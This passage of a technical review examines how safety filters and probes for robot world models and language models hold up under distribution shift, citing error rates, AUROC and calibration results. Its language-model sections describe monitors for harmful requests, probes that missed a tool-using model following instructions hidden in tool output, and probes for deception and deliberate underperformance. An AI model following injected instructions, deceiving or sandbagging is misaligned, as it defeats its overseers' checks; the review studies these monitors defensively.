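The same proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which are the dangerous kind of error. Because α_t starts at 0.2 and cannot fall below −0.05, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 0.25/0.05 = 5, however long the episode lasts. After 100 steps, that allows at most 25% misses, not 37%. The larger figure of 17 is the limit on how far misses can fall below the target, which would only make the filter too cautious.

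Both limits apply to the uncapped radius, however. When an error is larger than q_max, the search region excludes the true state, and the update rule cannot correct this. Cao and Bansal therefore chose q_max from calibration trajectories. For their arm simulation, they set it so that, with at least 95% probability, at most 10% of the errors in a new trajectory exceed the cap. Their theorem adds the two allowances, so with that same probability the share of misses is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T. After 100 steps, the bound is 47%, or 35% with the tighter limit. Those misses could all occur as the robot approaches an obstacle.

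The theorem also requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which is the assumption the adaptive method was meant to avoid. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter itself can violate this assumption. When it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that may be absent from the calibration data, and the model may predict them poorly. A slippery patch missing from the calibration data also violates the assumption. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

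### Fewer failures, more unfinished tasks

In the first of these experiments, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model and the probe were trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. Cao and Bansal tested the filters under normal conditions, where the model makes only its ordinary errors, and then under two kinds of shift. For the shifts, they changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or delayed the camera images by up to four steps.

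Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Under the shifts, it had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary filter. It also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the controller had never learned to resume after an intervention.

UNISafe had the fewest failures under the shifts, but it often stalled. It repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy, which could not return to familiar states. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's richer images and frequent contacts make disagreement more likely. The same disagreement score was therefore too low for the slippery car and too high for the arm, as one might expect of a score that measures unfamiliarity instead of error.

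Cao and Bansal argue that toppling a vase is irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves everything intact and the robot free to continue. By that argument, UNISafe has the safest record under the shifts, although a robot that keeps stalling is of little practical use.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements under three conditions: normal throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and normal throws with camera images delayed by ten frames (about two-thirds of a second). Each condition had 20 movements that fail without a filter and 20 that succeed without one. Testing four filters this way took 480 runs.

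All four filters rescued many of the failing throws under normal conditions. With the sudden jerk, ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe did well because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. With delayed images, the new filter still rescued many throws, twice as many as the next best filter. The delayed images looked normal, so UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold.

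With 20 failing throws per condition, that last gap amounts to at most ten throws. The replays also favored UNISafe because the recorded actions continued whatever the filter did, so the arm could not get stuck as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for 15 steps per second.

The tomato also caused a spike in prediction error when nothing had gone wrong, by bouncing unpredictably as the arm grasped the dustpan.

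### When the probe misreads a prediction

In the slippery-road example, the filter would fail even if the probe were right about every state. Inaccurate predictions can also make the probe less accurate, because it learned from real observations but has to classify predicted ones.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this in a driving simulator. They trained a probe to detect obstacles from a world model's latent state, and it distinguished states with obstacles from those without almost perfectly on data like its training data. On 200 new sequences, half of them with obstacles, its AUC was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they applied the same probe to latent states that the model had predicted from those sequences, the AUC fell to 0.79 after one predicted step and 0.71 after 15. A planner that relied on these predictions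 avoided none of the obstacles, although it avoided all 28 in other tests when the simulator supplied their positions.

Ensemble disagreement did not reveal the loss, scoring 0.52 at distinguishing predictions with obstacles from those without. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, and note that part of the drop may come from using the probe on a kind of input it had never seen. A better probe for predicted states might reduce the drop. But whatever its cause, the drop matters for a filter that uses the existing probe.

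In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) studied a similar problem with predicted images and tried to fix it. They used a simulated racing car that has to stay on the track, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole within six degrees of upright, and a small physical donkey car that has to stay in its lane. One network forecasts future images, and a safety evaluator, a probe that reads images, labels each forecast as safe or unsafe. They trained the evaluator on real camera images, but forecast images contain distortions that real ones do not, and these get worse as errors accumulate over a long forecast.

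To adapt the evaluator without new labels, Mao and colleagues used a form of unsupervised domain adaptation called MEMO. For each forecast image, it creates several altered copies, for example by rotating the image or changing its contrast. The evaluator gives each copy a probability of being safe, and the method averages these into p̄. It then adjusts the evaluator's weights by one small step that reduces the entropy

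−p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄).

Entropy is highest when p̄ is 0.5 and lowest when it is 0 or 1, so the step pushes the evaluator toward a confident answer that is the same for all copies. The adjusted evaluator then classifies the original image.

For each of the three systems, the researchers tested the evaluator on 500 strongly distorted forecast images labeled by hand. They calculated the F1 scores with "safe" as the target class.

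| | Real images | Forecast images | Forecast images with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, F1 | 99.6% | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Racing car, false-safe rate | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart pole, F1 | 99.7% | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| Cart pole, false-safe rate | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey car, F1 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Donkey car, false-safe rate | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

For the racing car, the evaluator missed 1 in 240 unsafe images when the images were real, but more than half when they were forecasts. For the donkey car, the F1 score fell by only three points even though the false-safe rate rose almost sevenfold.

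Adaptation reduced the false-safe rate most for the racing car and least for the cart pole. The donkey car gained least in F1, but its score had also fallen least. On real images, adaptation lowered F1 scores by at most 2.4 points. On a second set, which mixed distorted and ordinary forecasts, it reduced the racing car's false-safe rate from 23.5% to 4.4% but made almost no difference for the cart pole (9.9% without adaptation and 10.0% with it). An unadapted evaluator that read latent states directly had false-safe rates of 31%, 18% and 12% for the three systems on the distorted forecasts, all lower than the unadapted image evaluator's.

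The method uses no labels, so it reinforces the evaluator's existing prediction even when that prediction is wrong. If the evaluator classifies most copies of an unsafe image as safe, the adjustment makes it more confident that the image is safe.

Adaptation also cannot correct the forecast itself. Mao and colleagues designed it for distorted images and acknowledge that driving situations absent from the training data are a separate problem. Their whole system, which predicts future safety from past images, performs much worse than the evaluator does on real images. For the racing car at 180 steps ahead, the best predictor by F1 score reached an F1 of 79% and labeled 36% of unsafe outcomes as safe.

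## Probes on language models: when accuracy carries over to new inputs and when it does not

Most of the robot studies so far tested a probe on only one or two tasks. Researchers have tested language-model probes on many more kinds of new input, which gives better evidence of when held-out accuracy carries over. This evidence applies only loosely to robots, because the shifts tested are mostly changes in which texts the model receives, while a robot's own policy can lead it into physical states where the probe fails.

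A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. These vectors, called activations, serve as the latent state. A probe uses the activations from one layer to classify the text.

### A harmful request in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini model. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short texts, because training on long ones costs far more. They then tested them on long prompts, made by surrounding a short request with the code of whole software projects. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

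That probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. With a single set of weights, its score is

Σ exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

where y_j is the processed activation of token j, v determines the token's score and q determines its weight. Suppose each token of the harmful request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request's 100 tokens then carry 95% of the total weight in a 5,000-token prompt, but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt. Short training texts give the probe no reason to learn a larger ratio. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as overtriggering on long texts, but their figures show the opposite error. It raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long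 harmful ones.

Their new design, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. It uses several scoring vectors v_h, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results:

score = Σ over h of max over j of (v_h·y_j).

When a probe uses the maximum score across all tokens, adding harmless tokens can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless 5,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.5% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The rolling attention probe is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

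| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
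| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe, so its design could handle the task and it had lacked the right training data. But this training took 22 times the resources. The rolling attention probe did almost as well when trained only on short texts.

An overall score would have hidden much of this. Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request. The attention probe did better than MultiMax on this figure (3.5% against 5.4%, where lower is better), even though it missed 88% of the long harmful prompts and MultiMax missed almost none.

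For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the best design beat the simplest by about 4 points. The validation texts were all short, so the researchers couldn't use them to tell which probes would work on long texts.

Multi-turn conversations remained a problem for every probe design. In the harmful ones, the user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and gradually moves to malicious requests. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of these, even though its training data included synthetic examples of them. One likely reason is that the evidence is spread over several turns, so no single token or ten-token window contains enough of it. One probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 5% of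 the harmful conversations but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the harmful conversations and flagged 20% of the harmless ones.

### High-stakes conversations and the limits of AUROC

The most favorable evidence comes from probes that detect high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as conversations about medical advice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on conversations written by another language model, then tested the probes on six other datasets, five of which contained natural text such as medical records and chats. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models used as classifiers, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute.

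AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, at every possible threshold.

In early 2026, Wiryadi translated the test data into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and applied similar probes without retraining. AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on another. The drop from synthetic to natural text had been much larger, between 6% and 13%.

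A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false-safe rate, because an operator has to choose one threshold. When dangerous texts are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones, so the threshold has to be high. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous texts follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the centers of the curves are 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless center. This puts it at the center of the dangerous curve, so the probe misses half of all dangerous texts. Lowering the threshold until the probe misses only 10% raises the false-alarm rate to 15%. If one text in 1,000 is dangerous, the probe then raises more than 160 false alarms for every dangerous text it catches.

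The high-stakes probe shows the same weakness. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Their test may also have been easier than real use, because they removed texts with ambiguous stakes, which are the counterpart of near-violation states.

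Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used the same data to test a monitor that combined a probe with a word-based classifier and had an AUROC of 0.957. Gao set one threshold to keep false alarms below 5% and another to keep them below 10%, each with 95% confidence. At these thresholds, the monitor caught 64% and 74% of high-stakes texts, with actual false-alarm rates of 0.7% and 2.3%, respectively. The thresholds were stricter than necessary partly because only 69 harmless examples were available for calibration.

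Gao found a more serious problem when testing probes on a language model that used software tools and might follow malicious instructions hidden in their output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the model had followed such instructions. For the three main monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Gao calculated that chance would produce an excess this large only about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks.

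### Physical danger in household instructions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, built a probe called PRISM for language models that plan a robot's actions. They built it to detect dangerous instructions from the activation of the instruction's last token, including both openly dangerous ones, such as "ignite the curtain", and ones that are dangerous even though their words are harmless, such as "microwave an egg".

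PRISM was tested on 600 household instructions, half of them unsafe, with four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. Its accuracy was 86% to 88%, with a false alarm rate of 12% to 14%, and it caught 79% to 82% of the instructions whose danger was physical. A classifier that only weighted the words in each instruction reached 80% accuracy and caught 70% of the physical dangers, so much of PRISM's score didn't require any understanding of physics. Probes trained only on safe and openly dangerous instructions caught about 90% of the openly dangerous ones but only 20% to 33% of the physical dangers.

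To remove the word clues, the researchers built a second dataset in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and a place. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe combinations. The word classifier's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, while PRISM's was 0.905 on a random held-out split.

But a random split puts the same combination, worded differently, into both the training and the test data. A probe trained on labels that had nothing to do with physics still scored 0.735, because it could memorize combinations. When the researchers tested only on combinations absent from the training data, PRISM's AUROC fell to 0.718, and that of the probe with meaningless labels fell to 0.398. The latter is below chance because the dataset is balanced, so if a test combination is safe, the remaining combinations with the same object are more often unsafe. PRISM had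 therefore learned something about physical danger, but much less than the random split suggested. On a subset of 2,000 instructions with new combinations, it missed 31% of the unsafe instructions and flagged 35% of the safe ones.

PRISM also uses no camera images or other information about the robot's surroundings, so it can detect whether an instruction is usually dangerous, but not whether the microwave in front of the robot is already hot.

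### When the language model itself changes

In these tests the language model stayed the same. Updating the model can change its activations for identical text, just as further training of a vision model changed the latent states in one of the robot studies. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such drift for classifiers of toxic comments by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each comment. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

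A classifier's confidence can stay high even when it is wrong, because confidence depends on how far a vector lies from the classifier's boundary, and noise can push a vector far onto the wrong side. A system that passes only uncertain cases to a larger model would miss these errors.

However, the drift was much larger than the 2% of the vector's length, or about 1 degree, that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the original vector, which is enough to turn the vector by about 31 degrees.

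Even that doesn't fully explain the collapse. The paper estimates that the noise is about 0.6 times the size of a typical score, enough to reverse roughly one typical answer in 20. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves by the same small vector. This changes all scores by nearly the same amount, so their ranking, and therefore AUROC, should barely change. The result is a useful warning against relying on confidence, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a real update does.

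Tests with real updates give more mixed results. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to later versions of those models. In the versions trained on another model's written reasoning, activations for the same prompt had rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.011. A linear probe's score depends only on the activations' position along one direction, so they can move a long way in other directions without affecting it.

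*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on updated models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning (further training on new examples), but in only 1% to 3% after quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but in a different direction. For probes that detect high-stakes text, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of dangerous cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

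A fixed threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks inputs about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for 1% false alarms and then updated the language model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and reached 15% in the worst case. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison where the rate doubled or halved. Resetting the threshold using only stored harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate, but checking the false-safe rate afterward requires dangerous examples.

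### What separates the probes that transferred

Whether a shift breaks a pattern that the probe relied on explains the results better than the size of the shift does. Translation into Indonesian changed nearly every word but lowered AUROC by only one point. Adding harmless code left the harmful request intact, yet most probes with averaged scores then missed it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes for malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out data, but they caught 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them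 as harmless. The probes had learned how malicious prompts are usually phrased. Phrasing and harmfulness went together in the training data, as position and label did in the four-quadrant example, so held-out data from the same source couldn't show which one the probes had learned.

To guard against this, McKenzie and colleagues varied the tone, length, language and style of their invented conversations, and removed examples that a simple word classifier could identify from telltale words. The variety of languages may also explain why the probe had so little trouble with Indonesian, though nobody has tested this by training without that variety. Some word clues remained. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding just 32 examples from the intended setting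 to the training data improved the probe.

The choice of harmless examples also affects how good a probe looks. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but the researchers measured that rate on chats unrelated to deception. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in a harder test, where those prompts sounded harmful.

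Sometimes the activations contain a pattern that would transfer, but the probe gives too much weight to others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes on three unfamiliar datasets. A probe restricted to a small, well-chosen set of directions in the activations did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. Choosing those directions without the new data was harder. Using a language model to select directions that looked relevant to deception closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

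The closest parallel to policy shift is a probe trained on text that the monitored model did not write. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares such text with several kinds of the model's own text. Probes for behavior evident in the text stayed accurate. Probes for deception and deliberate underperformance lost much more accuracy when the subject changed, perhaps because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another. The paper recommends testing these probes on cases where the model has an actual incentive to misbehave.

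## Collecting data in thinly covered and near-violation states

Many of the failures so far involved states that were rare or missing in the training data, so an obvious remedy is to collect more data from such states. Some researchers look for thinly covered regions, where a world model is likely to predict badly, and others look for near-violation states, where a safety probe is likely to be wrong. These are often different states. A car crossing an empty parking lot for the first time is in no danger, while one squeezing past a parked van on its daily route may be centimeters from a collision.

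### Collecting data where predictions are unreliable

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang looked for thinly covered states. They built a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

They tested three signals that can reveal a bad prediction without labels or further training. The round-trip residual, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, measures how much a predicted latent state ẑ changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes the image again. A latent state that matches no realistic image tends to come back changed. The other two signals rely on the model's prediction process, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps. Flow instability measures how much the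 result changes during the later steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much the results differ when the model starts from different noise.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal then had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted images. However, the amount of motion alone did about as well as the signals at finding tasks on which the model predicted no better than repeating the last image, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.92 to 0.94.

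The round-trip residual then guided data collection. A planner proposed action sequences, the world model predicted 32 steps for each, and the agent carried out the first 16 steps of the sequence with the highest predicted residual before planning again. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task this way, and 50 from each of several other sources. They trained the model further on each set and measured how well it planned in the ten unseen tasks. The prediction column below shows, in decibels, how much better the predicted images were than a repeat of the last image.

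| New data | Prediction | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the residual | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The residual achieved 90% of the expert score without involving an expert or a person. Random data greatly improved the model's predictions but made it worse at planning, so average prediction quality was a poor guide to how well the model planned.

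The combined data's lead is less certain because it contained more trajectories than any individual source, and each score is based on only 30 episodes. On ten tasks the model had already learned, the combined data scored 0.308, below every individual source except random actions.

The prediction scores also depended on the source of the test data, with each model scoring higher than the other on the kind of data it was trained on. On recordings of the expert policy, the model trained on expert data scored +2.6 and the one trained on human play scored +2.2. On recordings of human play, they scored +3.0 and +5.6, respectively.

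Hansen and Wang measured prediction and task performance and used no safety labels. Residuals are high in unfamiliar states whether they are harmless or dangerous, so these results don't show how much collecting data this way would improve a safety probe.

### Errors that coverage does not explain

Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors are "inherently a data coverage issue". Their evidence partly supports this. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, and sampling every task equally during training improved predictions. But distance from the training data, the most direct measure of coverage they tested, had an AUROC of only 0.73 for identifying the badly predicted tasks, well below those of the three signals.

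Several earlier cases also count against the claim, because the mispredicted states looked familiar. They include the failed plans in the wall task, the Dreamer-style models that made errors when starting from familiar states, and the slippery road in *When World Models Lie*.

The slippery road could also count as a coverage problem, since recordings from the patch would fix the predictions. But the model did not distinguish the patch from ordinary road, so a signal computed before the car got there would have given no reason to record it.

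### Finding near-violation states

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest way to collect data near the safety boundary. The researcher trains a probe on a small labeled set, runs it on a large pool of unlabeled states, and picks those whose estimated probability of danger is closest to 50%. A person or simulator labels these states, then the researcher retrains the probe and repeats the process. If three states get probabilities of 2%, 45% and 97%, the researcher picks the 45% state for labeling.

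Labeling the states where the probe is least certain refines a boundary that the probe has already roughly found. If the probe gives a state a 2% probability of failure and that state is really a failure, nobody labels it and the mistake goes uncorrected, so it makes sense to use part of the labeling budget on random states. The method can also waste labels. If half of all identical-looking rice bottles are full, a good probe stays at 50%, and the method keeps selecting those bottles even though more labels cannot help.

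Another approach is to alter safe trajectories until they fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) take a successful robot demonstration and alter it at a chosen moment, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They leave earlier actions unchanged, try several severities, and run each altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot to see whether it fails. They keep both the failures and the successes, which together show roughly where success turns to failure.

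They used these sequences to train a world model that also predicts how well a task will go, and compared it with a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. On 484 failures and 1,196 successes held out from one group of tasks, the share of failures predicted as successes fell from 80% to 30%, and AUROC rose from 0.495, no better than guessing, to 0.743. False alarms also rose, from 31% to 38%. The failures were failures to complete a task, such as a missed grasp, and many would be harmless.

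The contrast between similar sequences seems to matter more than the number of failures. With equal numbers of failures, the altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successful and failed sequences, compared with 0.014 for fresh failures from the robot's own policy. However, the held-out sequences used the same kinds of interference as the training data. When Xu and colleagues left a kind of interference out of training, the improvement carried over to it unevenly.

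Their results also show that judging a model by missed failures alone can be misleading. On a group of longer tasks, the model missed only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes.

A third approach trains on near misses, which are failures that closely resemble a success. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes near misses as valuable because telling them apart from successes requires fine spatial detail and because robot policies often fail in this way. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) match each success with the most similar-looking failure at about the same point in the same task. Their training loss includes a term max{0.7 − d, 0}, where d is the distance between the two predicted futures in latent space. A pair with d = 0.2 adds 0.5 to the loss, and a pair more than 0.7 apart adds nothing. This method uses similar pairs to train a model, whereas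 Mootz and colleagues used matched scene pairs to test a filter.

### Near misses for a self-driving car

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows in detail how near-miss training works. The study started with a model that predicts future camera images and the car's path over the next four seconds. The model had learned by imitating human drivers, so its training data contained many good paths and few bad ones. Sampling from the model could not supply bad paths, because eight paths sampled for the same scene differed by only 2 centimeters on average.

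The researchers instead took a fixed library of about 16,000 paths. For each training scene, they kept the paths that lay less than 1 meter from the human driver's path on average. They replayed the recorded traffic and scored each path with an automatic evaluator, which gives zero for serious violations such as leaving the road or causing a collision. Paths that scored zero counted as near misses, unless they were within 0.3 meters of the human path. Each training step used up to 16 near misses.

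One part of the training loss pushes the model's path away from each near miss:

max { 0.9a − d, 0 }

where a is the distance from the near miss to the human path, and d is the distance from the near miss to the model's path. If a is 0.8 meters, the penalty applies when the model's path comes within 0.72 meters of the near miss. Copying the human path exactly costs nothing, because d is then 0.8. The other new part trains the model to score the human path above the near misses, given the camera image. This score resembles a safety probe, but the researchers discard it after training and report no error rates for it.

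Extra training with near misses raised the driving score on a benchmark of difficult scenes from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. The same amount of extra training without near misses gave 38.2, so most of the gain came from the near misses. The researchers tried different settings on this same benchmark, and 40.4 was the best result. The others scored 39.0 to 39.8, still above the score without near misses.

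The car left the road less often but was no better at avoiding collisions, a difference the combined score hides. In the initial scenes, the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6 in the initial scenes and from 79.5 to 79.2 in the follow-up scenes.

Results were similarly uneven in a second simulator, where the car's actions determine what it sees next. The overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but all of the gain came from easy scenes (64.0 to 81.7). The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. In one example, the new model hit a stopped car that the original model had braked for.

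Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits on coverage. Rare maneuvers that are missing from the library never become near misses. The evaluator gives every violation the same score of zero, regardless of type or severity. Distance in meters does not account for timing, although the same path can be safe now and cause a collision two seconds later. Of the training samples, 14% had no usable near miss, and only about 9% of the near misses were within half a meter of the human path.

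Omitting a type of failure from the collected data can raise a warning system's miss rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a system designed to miss 5% of failures. The miss rate stayed near 5% when one type of failure made up a quarter or half of the data, even if that type became more or less common later. When the data omitted that type, the miss rate rose as that type became more common.

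### Classifiers trained with and without boundary data

The most direct comparison is with collision checking for robot arms. In *CSSDF-Net*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how far an arm's joint angles are from the collision boundary, with negative values for collisions. The sign of the output is therefore a safety prediction, although the network's inputs are joint angles and obstacle positions instead of a latent state.

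To find boundary points, they take a safe position and the nearest colliding one, and check whether the midpoint collides. If it does, they replace the colliding position with the midpoint, and otherwise they replace the safe one. Each check halves the gap, so ten checks shrink it about a thousandfold.

| Training data | Share near the boundary | Average error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0% | 0.126 |
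| Equal numbers of safe and colliding positions | 0.01% | 0.103 |
| With boundary points added | 35.6% | 0.075 |

Balancing the classes reduced the error by 18%, and adding boundary points reduced it by another 27%, so the location of the examples mattered as well as the number of unsafe ones. But Chen and colleagues don't state whether the three networks shared a validation set. If each network's validation data came from its own sampling method, part of the 27% reduction could be an artifact, because distances near the boundary are small and easier to predict closely. They also don't report how often each network classified a collision as safe.

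In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) compared failure detectors directly, although their extra data covered failures in general, not only near misses. Their robot passes a reel from one arm to the other and stacks it. They took the robot's movements from recorded failures, inserted them into successful recordings, and had a world model generate video of the result. They labeled each video by what it showed, because the transferred movement did not always cause the intended failure.

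A detector trained on 66 real episodes caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean episodes. With 75 generated clips added to the training data, it caught 33 failures and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and no false alarms in 41 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

### Damage, noisy labels and excess caution

Collecting this kind of data with a real robot means breaking things, or nearly breaking them, so researchers often use simulators. Tabbara and colleagues, for example, added noise to a simulated car's controller to make it collide more often.

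Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy in simulation that then takes over whenever an exploring policy comes too close to failure. This protects the robot, but if the safety policy intervenes early, the robot can't record the states closest to the boundary. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) needs no failures because it flags runs that differ from successful ones. Like UNISafe, this method can flag harmless novelty as dangerous.

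Labels are also least reliable near the boundary. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) sets most of its labels by the distance between a robot and the nearest person or obstacle. A distance sensor with a typical error of 5 centimeters would mislabel 34% of states that are 2 centimeters from the threshold, but almost none that are 20 centimeters away. Even a perfect probe would appear only 66% accurate on the closer states.

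Some failures, such as an object about to topple, are also hard to recognize in a single image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could label failures automatically and reported a best accuracy of only 0.547 on short clips. Asking which of two states is safer yields a ranking but does not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies.

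Too much failure data can also make a robot overcautious. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore limited collisions to 1.5% of the samples used to train the value estimate. The robot still collided less often than one trained only on successes. Failures can also harm a policy that only imitates its data. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed runs lowered an imitating policy's success rate from 15.1% to 13.6%, but raised the best success rate of a policy trained inside a world model from 20.5% to 22.5%.

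### What an enriched test set measures

Collecting extra failures for a test set changes what the score means. In the test set that Santhosh and colleagues used, 45% of episodes contained a failure, whereas only 4% of the data in the robot recordings for *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* was unsafe.

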